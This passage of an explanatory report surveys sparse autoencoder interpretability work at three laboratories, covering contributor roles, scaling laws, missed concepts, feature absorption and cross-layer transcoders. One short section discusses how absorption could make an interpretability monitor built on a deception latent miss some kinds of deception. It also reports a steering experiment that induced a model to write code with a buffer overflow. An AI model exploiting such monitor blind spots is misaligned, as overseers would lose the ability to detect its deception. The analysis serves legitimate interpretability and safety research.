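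| Work | Number | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and experiments | 10 | Templeton, Conerly, Marcus, Lindsey, Bricken, Chen, Pearce, Citro, Ameisen, Cunningham |
| Infrastructure, experiments and leadership | 1 | Henighan |
| Infrastructure only | 2 | Jones, Rees |
| Experiments only | 11 | Turner, McDougall, MacDiarmid, Tamkin, Durmus, Hume, Mosconi, Freeman, Sumers, Batson, Jermyn |
| Experiments and leadership | 1 | Olah |
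| Leadership only | 1 | Carter |

Of the 13 people who built software, 11 also ran experiments, but 12 of the 23 people who worked on experiments built none of the software. So hardly anyone specialised in engineering, and most of the specialists studied the finished SAEs.

The paper marks two authors, Adly Templeton and Tom Conerly, as core contributors. Templeton wrote the code that splits an SAE across several chips, and worked with Conerly to enlarge the system for collecting activations. Jonathan Marcus built the orchestrator that runs the cluster jobs, and wrote the new shuffle with Conerly's help. The three who did this engineering also ran most of the experiments that improved the training method, together with Trenton Bricken.

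One of the bigger improvements began with Bricken. The 2023 recipe held every direction in the dictionary to a length of one. Bricken proposed letting the directions take any length, and multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its direction:

sparsity penalty = λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖)

Here fᵢ is the strength of a latent and ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of its direction. Under the old penalty, if directions could have any length, the SAE could reduce its loss without changing the reconstruction by halving a latent's strength and doubling its direction's length. The new penalty uses the product of the two, so this change no longer reduces the loss.

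Bricken tried the idea on a related problem, and Conerly and Templeton then confirmed that it helped here. The three of them, together with Marcus and Henighan, described the new recipe in Anthropic's April bulletin. They believed this was their most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*.

The five also said they generally favoured such a proposal if it consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or if it simplified the method and left the loss about the same. They checked this across several dictionary sizes, sparsity settings and language models. With a rule like this, seniority matters less, because anyone who can run the experiment can show that an idea works. It also means that someone has already decided what counts as better. The five acknowledged that they had concentrated on lowering the loss and had not grappled with the fact that lower loss wasn't their ultimate objective.

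Other technical choices came from the people doing the work. Conerly argued for regularly training standard SAEs, which the team used to catch mistakes in its code. Hoagy Cunningham, with Templeton's help, tested whether SAEs would work on Sonnet's residual stream instead of its neurons, and the team then used the residual stream for all three SAEs. Jack Lindsey, Conerly and Henighan ran the scaling experiments that determined how long to train the largest of the three. Henighan, the project's lead, had also written the first prototype of the orchestrator.

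The larger decisions are harder to attribute. Templeton and colleagues describe scaling SAEs as a major priority for the team after October 2023, and they used scaling laws to decide how to allocate a given amount of compute. They don't say who chose that priority or set the amount of compute.

According to Anthropic, the team planned its research around the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which then committed the company to reaching safety milestones before developing or deploying more capable models. The policy left a lot of room for choice, and Anthropic described the daily work as very exploratory. Olah, Carter, Jermyn, Joshua Batson and Henighan wrote the team's April hiring notice, so they probably had the most say over how it grew. A small group may well have chosen the method and the pace of hiring, even though many people made the technical decisions.

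Anthropic published a roundtable video with its recruitment post. Strad, a recent graduate who summarised the video on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the team described its engineers and scientists as intertwined, and that it often valued breadth over deep skill in one area. The video adds little support because it is Anthropic repeating its own claim. The contribution statement is stronger evidence, at least for the people who built the systems.

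### OpenAI's nine authors

The paper by Gao and colleagues names Leo Gao as its primary contributor and Tom Dupré la Tour, Henk Tillman and Jeffrey Wu as core research contributors. Gao wrote the training code, the kernels and the code that splits an SAE across chips. He also ran most of the experiments on scaling and SAE design, and devised one of the tests of SAE quality. At Anthropic, about a dozen people shared the equivalent work.

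The other three also had mixed roles:

- Wu studied what happens to the model's predictions when a latent is removed, built the website for viewing latents, and managed the core researchers.
- Tillman worked on the system for collecting activations and on automatic explanations of latents.
- Dupré la Tour came closest to doing only research. He implemented two rival kinds of SAE as baselines, compared different layers of GPT-2 and helped refine the scaling laws.

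The remaining five authors advised or managed. Gabriel Goh suggested the TopK rule, which other researchers had published in 2013 and which became the centre of the method. Rajan Troll advised on optimisation and systems. Alec Radford suggested adding a constant, e, to the scaling law:

loss = αxᵝ + e

Here x is the amount of compute or the number of latents, and β is negative. The constant e is the minimum loss that remains however large x grows, whereas without it the predicted loss would approach zero. The team did not initially see why there should be a minimum, but including e made the formula fit the results substantially better. The minimum may exist because some of the model's activity is noise with no structure for an SAE to learn.

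This paper had five advisers and managers for four people who built and tested things, which is nearly the reverse of the common picture of a few leads and many engineers. In one way it is closer to that picture than Anthropic's paper, because Goh and Radford supplied important ideas that others mostly carried out. But Wu managed the project, not Goh or Radford, and he also wrote code.

The last two authors, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which included the interpretability group. Both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team before the paper came out in June. The main runs must have been finished when they left, so the departures probably made little difference to the paper. They could have mattered more for the group's later work, since it had lost its two representatives in the company's leadership. The paper can't show how many of the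 group's researchers continued working on SAEs, or under whom.

OpenAI's project depended heavily on Gao, who wrote most of the training system and ran most of the experiments with it. The work would have been at risk if Gao had left halfway through. By releasing the code, OpenAI made later users of the method less dependent on one person.

### Google DeepMind's ten authors

Seven of the Gemma Scope paper's ten authors did the technical work, while Neel Nanda, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan provided leadership and advice. Nanda also wrote the paper's list of open problems and coordinated the launch. In its announcement, Google DeepMind (2024) instead counted Nanda among the eight people who produced Gemma Scope, and listed only Shah and Dragan as advisers.

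The other seven divided the work more clearly than their counterparts elsewhere. According to Lieberum and colleagues, Tom Lieberum and Vikrant Varma designed and wrote the training code, with help from Arthur Conmy. The training code built on earlier interpretability code, most of which János Kramár wrote. Kramár also wrote a library that let the team adapt its code to the newest Gemma models, and Nicolas Sonnerat helped to release it. Lieberum ran the evaluations and led the work on fast data loading, with Varma and Lewis Smith. Senthooran Rajamanoharan developed the JumpReLU design and led the training of the SAEs. Conmy trained some additional SAEs and led the public release, and Smith wrote the tutorial.

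Varma, Kramár, Smith and Sonnerat are therefore credited only for software and documentation, but their earlier work suggests they did more than carry out somebody else's plan. DeepMind's researchers had already published two papers in 2024 that proposed new designs for SAEs, one of which introduced JumpReLU. Varma and Kramár co-wrote both, Smith one and Sonnerat the other.

Smith had also investigated whether the encoder was limiting an SAE's performance. He kept a trained dictionary, discarded the encoder and searched directly for the best few latents to rebuild each activation vector. Google DeepMind reported in its April 2024 update that SAEs with many active latents had learned better dictionaries than SAEs with few, even when the search could use only a few latents at a time. Gemma Scope was mainly a release of tools, so it needed more software than most research papers.

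Counting the authors of all three papers by the same rules gives this comparison:

| Paper | Authors | Built software | Ran experiments or training | Did both | Only led or advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues (Anthropic) | 26 | 13 | 23 | 11 | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues (OpenAI) | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Lieberum and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The differences come partly from how the laboratories wrote their contribution statements. Anthropic's is much the longest and credits small tasks, such as making one web page faster, so its authors had more chances to appear in two columns. Still, none of the papers has the large group of pure engineers that people commonly imagine. DeepMind's has the most, with four, and all four had recently helped write research papers.

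Google DeepMind's update also shows that some of the team's direction came from outside the company. The team wanted to study the basic science of SAEs as well as scale them, which included testing Anthropic's ideas. Anthropic had proposed "ghost grads", an extra loss intended to prevent dead latents. The team found that ghost grads worked less well than resampling, which resets dead latents during training, but became competitive when the team multiplied the extra loss by the proportion of latents that were dead. The team tried other suggestions from Anthropic and adopted only one, a change to a setting of the training algorithm.

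OpenAI borrowed too, basing one of its two ways of choosing a dictionary size and training length on an analysis that Anthropic had published that April. Leads at OpenAI and DeepMind did not have to come up with these experiments themselves, because another laboratory had already published the idea.

### Why author counts mislead

*Towards Monosemanticity* had 25 authors, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* had 26. Between the two papers, Anthropic moved from a model with 512 neurons to a commercial one, and its largest dictionary grew 256-fold. The number of authors is evidently a very poor measure of how much engineering a project took.

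Latents per author is also a poor measure of productivity, because the teams did different work. Anthropic's three SAEs had about 39 million latents in total, or 1.5 million per author, while Gemma Scope's 30 million come to 3 million per author, which makes DeepMind's researchers look twice as productive. DeepMind trained many SAEs of moderate size and evaluated them mostly with standard measurements, whereas about half of Anthropic's authors studied what the latents did. In each laboratory, about four people ran most of the training and design experiments, so those groups were much closer in size than the author lists.

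*Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, but Anthropic's interpretability team had only 18 members in May 2024, so at least eight authors must have come from elsewhere. The paper doesn't list anyone's team, but the credited contributions suggest who those eight were. Seven authors are credited only with finding particular latents, mostly ones related to safety, and an eighth, Edward Rees, only with helping to add support for images. None of these eight is an author of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a later Anthropic paper on circuit tracing, while all of the other 18 are. The match with the team's size could be a coincidence, since people may have joined or left the team, but the simplest explanation is that other teams lent their researchers for the safety work.

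Many people who made the projects possible were not authors. At Anthropic, a Systems team maintained the computing cluster, and two other teams had trained the model the SAEs were applied to. Four more people helped with a dataset of unsafe code. Lieberum and colleagues thank Alex Tomala for engineering support, and three people at Neuronpedia for the interactive demonstration and the pages that display each latent. Without Neuronpedia, DeepMind would have had to build these itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

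OpenAI's list has similar gaps. Gao and colleagues credit two people who are not authors. Carroll Wainwright provided the original idea and code for one of their analyses, and someone named only as Cathy helped Wu find latents related to safety. An engineer who keeps a shared cluster running may save an SAE team months of work without appearing in any contribution statement. Such omissions make the builders in these papers look more self-sufficient than they were.

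### Staffing since 2024

Anthropic's figure of 18 is now more than two years old. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) has 27 authors, including nine who had not worked on the Sonnet paper. That is roughly the growth Anthropic was planning when it advertised for seven or more people. But some of the nine may have been on loan too, so the team did not necessarily have 27 members.

The evidence from Google DeepMind is better. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes a larger successor to Gemma Scope, has only six authors. It came out on 19 December 2025, the same day as Google DeepMind's blog post *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which is credited to the Language Model Interpretability Team.

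The new suite covers five sizes of Gemma 3, each in a base and a chat version. For every layer of these ten models, it has 12 SAEs and eight transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. DeepMind also trained dictionaries that span several layers, and McDougall and colleagues considered the engineering harder than it had been the first time. Doubling the number of layers in such a dictionary quadruples the computation in a simple implementation, because latents in each layer contribute to all later layers.

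Callum McDougall led most of this. He wrote the displays and the automatic tests of whether latents were interpretable, and he managed the release, while Nanda advised. He had co-authored Anthropic's Sonnet paper in 2024, so people as well as ideas were moving between the laboratories.

One person could lead so much of the project partly because others had already done much of the work. At DeepMind, McDougall and colleagues adapted the training code that Lieberum and Varma had designed, and kept the first project's methods for shuffling data and splitting single-layer SAEs across chips. They started the SAEs for chat models from those for the base models, and built the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. They also used a version of the kernels Gao had written at OpenAI, so the computation for a multi-layer dictionary grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers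 instead of its square.

Here too, the number of authors is a poor guide to how many people contributed, and the author list can't show who was still on the team. Varma and Smith are not authors of the second paper, although McDougall adapted Varma's code and Smith's tutorial. Kramár is an author, but the contribution statement doesn't mention him. The small number of authors may also reflect a change of priorities, because Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team had given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority by then.

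This evidence doesn't show how large any of the three teams is in 2026, who leads them now, or what kinds of engineer they want to hire. It also doesn't establish whether AI coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, have eased the engineer shortage Anthropic complained of in 2024.

Agents have probably helped, because much of the work listed in these contribution statements is fairly ordinary software, such as web pages for viewing latents, pipelines for moving data and changes that make old code run on a new model. A person can usually tell quickly whether such code works. Mistakes in the training code are harder to notice. Finding one can take another full training run and somebody who knows what to look for, however quickly the code was written.

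One person led most of Gemma Scope 2, a larger release than the one seven people produced in 2024. McDougall and colleagues credit other people's code for part of that saving in labour, and their contribution statement doesn't mention coding agents. Agents may also have helped, but the paper gives no way to separate their effect from that of the inherited code. A fair test of that effect would give the same starting code to comparable teams with and without agents, and none of these papers reports one.

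## What did larger dictionaries reveal, and where did scaling fall short?

The large runs of 2024 found readable latents in commercial language models, some for quite abstract concepts. But the runs also missed much of what the models represent, and researchers have since found that the latents have faults a bigger dictionary doesn't fix.

### Choosing the size of a run in advance

Training a dictionary with tens of millions of latents takes a lot of compute, so the teams wanted to choose its settings in advance. Because compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, the same amount can train many latents briefly or fewer for longer. In April 2024, Anthropic looked for the best balance by training many small SAEs on a four-layer transformer. The researchers recorded which combination gave the lowest loss at each level of compute and suggested extending the trend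 to plan larger runs.

Templeton and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet. The lowest loss fell approximately as a power law with compute, so each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by about the same percentage. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. They used these trends to decide how long to train the dictionary of 34 million latents and which learning rates to try.

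Gao and colleagues also used this method on GPT-4, but called it arguably unprincipled for SAEs. People train a language model for its predictions, so a lower loss is what they want. They train an SAE for its latents, and a larger dictionary can reach a lower reconstruction error without having better ones. So the OpenAI team also trained SAEs of various sizes until they stopped improving, and fitted a formula to the error that remained:

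L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here n is the number of latents and k is the number active on each token. L is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation vector. With 32 active latents, the formula reduces to:

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 × n^−0.163 + 0.20

The first term is about 0.16 for a million latents, 0.10 for 16 million and 0.05 for a billion, though the last figure extrapolates far beyond anything OpenAI trained. Halving the term takes about 70 times as many latents. According to the formula, the other 0.20 of the error remains however many latents are added. Letting 128 latents be active instead of 32 lowers that remainder only to about 0.18.

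OpenAI's largest SAE was not part of this fit. The team trained its 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, but didn't have enough compute to continue until the SAE stopped improving. Even so, only 7% of its latents were dead, compared with 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary. OpenAI therefore had roughly 15 million working latents and Anthropic about 12 million, although Anthropic's dictionary was twice the size. Both teams counted a latent as dead after 10 million tokens of inactivity, so some "dead" latents may respond only to something very rare.

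### What the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to

The table compares the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained. Its last column shows how many latents correspond to a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents | San Francisco latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
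| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

Templeton and colleagues closely tested four latents, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. To measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent is active, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations of each latent from 0 (the latent is irrelevant to the passage) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations all matched the proposed meaning well, and weaker ones matched it less closely. The bridge latent, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

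The researchers had picked these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the scores are weak evidence about the millions of others. A user would also want to know a latent's sensitivity, meaning whether it is active every time the concept appears, but the team found this much harder to measure than specificity. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent on every version.

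Steering gave better evidence that the labels were right. When the researchers set the bridge latent to ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. They had inferred the latent's meaning only from passages where it was active, then predicted its effect in conversations where it was normally inactive.

The most convincing case is a latent for errors in code. It was active on division by zero, on a misspelled variable name in Python, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers set it high on a correct program, the model produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they set it strongly negative on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. A latent that only recognised certain words would be unlikely to do all this.

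Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the SAE's latents merely duplicated individual neurons. Of the latents they sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. In an automated test of 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, the latents were significantly easier to interpret on average.

Other latents responded to deception, flattery, biological weapons and insecure code. When the researchers set the insecure-code latent to five times its maximum, the model wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a common security flaw. They warned against reading much into such examples, since the human writing used to train a model covers all these subjects. They had not shown that any of the latents could help make a model safer.

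They also found that strongly active latents are not necessarily important. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California mattered to the answer but ranked only 70th and 97th by activation strength. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps at this layer.

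OpenAI's results on GPT-4 were more mixed. Gao and colleagues found some latents that responded to one concept in several languages, and others that responded to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But when they looked at random activations as well as the strongest ones, a large fraction of the random ones, especially in GPT-4, didn't fit one consistent meaning. The researchers hoped better techniques and greater scale would fix this.

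### The concepts that were missing

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues could find latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The researchers gave the model a short prompt naming the concept, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each. A person then judged whether any of the explanations was specifically about that concept. A poor explanation could make a latent look absent, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 60%.

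"Scaling Monosemanticity" also searched for latents matching 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

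An SAE with a billion latents would have about 7 trillion parameters, even on a residual stream as narrow as Gemma 2 9B's. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE has to see each feature a fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Compute would then grow with the square of that number, so going from 12 million live latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much. OpenAI's measurements on GPT-4 suggest that data can grow more slowly, which would reduce the multiple to about 1,500. But Gao and colleagues pointed out that their trend must break at some point, because each latent would eventually get almost no data to learn from.

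Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They wrote that finding all of them in every layer would take much more compute than training the language model had, which they considered untenable, and they called for far more efficient algorithms. *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced OpenAI's SAEs, also estimated that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features.

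An SAE can represent a concept even without a dedicated latent for it. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. That may be enough to reconstruct the activations, but someone searching the dictionary for New York City could easily miss this combination.

### How much of GPT-4 the dictionary kept

To find out how much the SAE left out, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The usual measure compares this damage with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. By that measure, the 16-million-latent SAE did very well, avoiding 98.2% of the damage that zeroing caused.

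Comparing a reconstruction with zeroing the whole residual stream is too easy a test, because zeroing wrecks the model and even a poor reconstruction looks good next to that. The OpenAI team instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the reconstruction, and found that it was about 10% of the compute used for GPT-4.

This figure comes from prediction loss, so it doesn't show which abilities GPT-4 lost. But the drop is large for replacing activations at a single layer, and a full description of the latents would still leave out part of what makes GPT-4 better than a model trained with much less compute. Large runs at other laboratories reported the share of variance explained or the prediction loss, which are harder to relate to capability.

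### Why low losses and high scores can mislead

The scaling laws predict loss, which is only a proxy for interpretability. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of which is active at a time. It could achieve perfect reconstruction and maximum sparsity by keeping a separate latent for each activation vector, but the latents would not help explain the activations.

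At Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their numerical measures, but the latents became less interpretable for reasons they couldn't identify. Anthropic had already warned in April that the link between loss and usefulness might break down at sufficient scale.

The alternative was to score the latents for interpretability directly. With millions of latents, a language model has to do most of the scoring, which had its own problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained token embeddings (the initial vector for each token), and the rest had learned nothing about language.

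For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters explained what each of 100 sampled latents responded to. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Reconstruction measures were often similar too.

The scores did carry some information. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that the same token had a different embedding each time it appeared. Latents from this control scored close to chance. The random networks also scored relatively low at the smallest model sizes, consistent with an earlier test by Bricken and colleagues on their one-layer transformer, but the gap between random and trained networks narrowed as the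 models grew.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse. Most words are absent from most passages, and a random network may pass this structure on, so an SAE can find a latent for a single word even if the network has computed nothing interesting. Heap and colleagues found some support for this when they looked at which tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random networks, latents at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. So the SAEs picked up something that the trained models had learned, but the scores did not measure it.

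The comparison between latents and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet relied on a similar automated score, so it is now weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024. The evidence for the code-error latent is much stronger, because the latent responded to the same kind of mistake in three programming languages and changing it altered the model's answers as expected. A latent for a single word would not explain these results.

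### How latents split and absorb one another

The San Francisco latents in the table are an example of feature splitting, like the base64 latent that became three in 2023. Splitting can be useful, since the new latents may distinguish things a researcher cares about. Larger dictionaries also contain concepts that are missing from smaller ones. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

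Scaling falls short when the new latents split existing concepts instead of adding new ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites earlier experiments in reporting that many latents in larger dictionaries are only narrower versions of existing ones. For instance, a latent for punctuation may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. If the language model uses the general category, the larger dictionary describes the model less accurately.

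Absorption is more serious, because a latent can look correct while missing some of the cases it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent in a Gemma Scope SAE that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". Instead, a latent for the word "short" is active and carries the information about the first letter.

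The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length one at right angles, and the model's activations for the word are their sum. With one latent for each direction, both have to be active at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The SAE can instead point the "short" latent along the sum of the two directions, which has a length of √2:

- separate latents: λ(1 + 1) = 2λ
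- one combined latent: λ√2 ≈ 1.4λ

Both versions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the one with the combined latent has a lower sparsity penalty. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would include the S direction twice.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it combined two of them in this way when one could occur only with the other, as "short" can occur only with an initial S.

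The researchers also checked that the real "short" latent was supplying the first-letter information. Its direction aligned with the S direction only about a fifth as closely as the main latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly on the word, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's ability to identify the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect once the S component had been taken out of its direction.

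Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of openly released ones. The test probably undercounts it, because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, instead looks for words where the letter latents supply less of the relevant direction than the activations contain, so it can also detect partial absorption. It gives the example of a latent that is active on 95% of words beginning with S and misses an arbitrary 5%.

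The same problem could affect a latent for deception, where it would matter more than it does for first letters. A monitor that relied on this latent might miss particular kinds of deception that had separate latents. The latent's strongest examples would still look convincing, and high specificity scores would not reveal the problem because they are measured only on text where the latent is active.

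Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, wider and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Finding rare concepts takes more latents, but adding them can make the latents for common concepts less reliable. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing the size or sparsity of a dictionary was not enough to solve absorption.

### Would still larger dictionaries find more?

The frequency pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet suggests that each increase in live latents should bring in rarer concepts, as long as the SAE can't lower its loss more by using the extra latents another way. A concept that varies continuously, such as a compass bearing, might lie on a circle in the activations instead of along a single direction. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. An SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with more and more latents, each for a smaller arc.

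Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this could do to a large dictionary. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller than α, the number found grows only as:

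N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were simple directions. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the manifold took up nearly all the other latents. The loss would still fall along a smooth power law, so a team watching only the scaling curve would not notice the problem.

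It is uncertain whether this happens in real models. The effect appeared when the artificial manifolds were hollow, with every point equally far from the centre. When the feature's strength also varied, which is probably more realistic, extra latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. Michaud and colleagues considered this the strongest argument against the worst case.

They also looked for crowded latents in some of the Gemma Scope SAEs. In a few, between 10 and 100 latents pointed in almost the same direction as another latent. In the one SAE they examined closely, all of these latents were dead, so the SAE was not using them to cover a manifold. These results show no sign of massive waste in the smaller dictionaries, but they don't rule out the problem in a dictionary of 34 million latents.

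More recently, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Geometric Wall* that the benefit of adding latents varies between layers in ways that a law fitted at one layer can't explain. The shape of the activations predicted these differences in both models they studied. They then tested 150 artificial manifolds, varying the number of dimensions and the curvature separately. The number of dimensions determined how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size.

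If this holds for larger models, a laboratory that wants to cover every layer can't plan all its runs from one scaling law. It also suggests that some of the minimum error in OpenAI's formula could come from curved structure that a sum of a few straight directions approximates badly, as well as from the noise that Gao and colleagues suspected. More latents might slowly reduce the error from curved structure, or reducing it might require a method that doesn't assume every feature is a straight line.

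## How did circuit tracing build on the same tools?

An SAE shows which latents are active at one point in a model, but not what activated them or how the model then used them. In the Kobe Bryant test on Claude 3 Sonnet, some latents that mattered to the answer ranked far down the list by activation strength.

Training an SAE at every layer doesn't solve this, because an MLP sits between one layer's latents and the next. Each neuron in the MLP responds nonlinearly to the whole residual stream, so one latent's effect on a later one depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP's neurons with its own latents. Leaving attention aside, an earlier latent's effect on a later one is then the earlier latent's strength multiplied by how well the direction it writes matches the direction the later one reads.

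On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that used this to trace how a model arrives at an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, mostly using an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small commercial model. Other researchers had already traced circuits through single-layer transcoders, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged that their own graphs used essentially the same core logic.

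### Training a cross-layer transcoder

Anthropic's version was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. At the third layer, for example:

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁→₃a₁ + D₂→₃a₂ + D₃→₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at that layer, a₃ holds the strengths of the latents that read there, and ŷ₃ is the CLT's estimate of the MLP's output. The matrix D₁→₃ contains the directions that the first layer's latents write to the third. Training reduces the squared error between estimated and real outputs, added up over all layers, plus a penalty for each latent:

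λ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

The penalty multiplies a latent's strength, aᵢ, by the length of its directions, ‖dᵢ‖, as Trenton Bricken had proposed for SAEs in 2024. The tanh function levels off at 1, so doubling the strength of an already strong latent adds almost nothing to the penalty. This avoids most of the pressure that the L1 variant puts on strong latents.

The main reason for letting latents write to many layers is that models often write the same information in several layers. In many models, the numbers in the residual stream grow from layer to layer, so information written early fades unless later layers write it again. Single-layer transcoders need a new latent for each repetition. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, they produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The CLT replaced this path with latents in the first layer. For a similar prompt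 about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the answer was 3.7 steps long with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a CLT.

The extra connections take up a lot of memory. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. A latent writes to about half the layers on average, so the parameters come to roughly:

- encoder: 5 million × 3,584 ≈ 18 billion
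- decoder: 5 million × 3,584 × 21.5 ≈ 385 billion

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) would have more than 40 times as many parameters as the model it imitates. Training it on 3 billion tokens would take an estimated 6.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100 running at half its theoretical speed. Eight such chips would need about 20 days. A CLT with 2 million latents for the smaller Gemma 2 2B, trained on 1 billion tokens, would take about 210 hours.

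Anthropic's own CLTs had from 300,000 to 10 million latents for the 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Haiku. The largest Haiku CLT is close in size to the biggest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet, but its latents are spread over all the layers. It was trained on about 16 billion tokens, compared with 3 billion for the largest CLT on the 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues didn't publish how much compute these runs used. If Haiku were as wide and deep as Gemma 2 9B, which is only a guess, its largest CLT would have taken 32 times as much compute as the one in their estimate, or about 120,000 H100 hours.

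### Putting the CLT in place of the MLPs

The researchers then replaced every MLP's output with the CLT's estimate and left the attention layers unchanged. They call the result a replacement model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

That test was harder than one on ordinary text because the researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The figure applies only to the small model, though. Haiku's largest CLT had about twice the reconstruction error (21.7%, compared with 11.5%) even though it used 235 latents per token instead of 88, so Haiku's replacement model may well match the original less often.

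Errors build up because the CLT was trained only on the original model's activations. After a small error in an early layer, later latents receive inputs unlike any in the training data.

The substitute model gave a different answer from the original half the time, so Ameisen and colleagues built a corrected version for each prompt they studied. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They held these fixed, along with the factors by which the model rescales the residual stream. Then, for every token and layer, they added an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's estimate.

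The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The outputs match by construction, so the match is no evidence that the CLT arrives at the answer in the same way. Even a CLT that had learned nothing would match, because the error terms would make up the whole difference.

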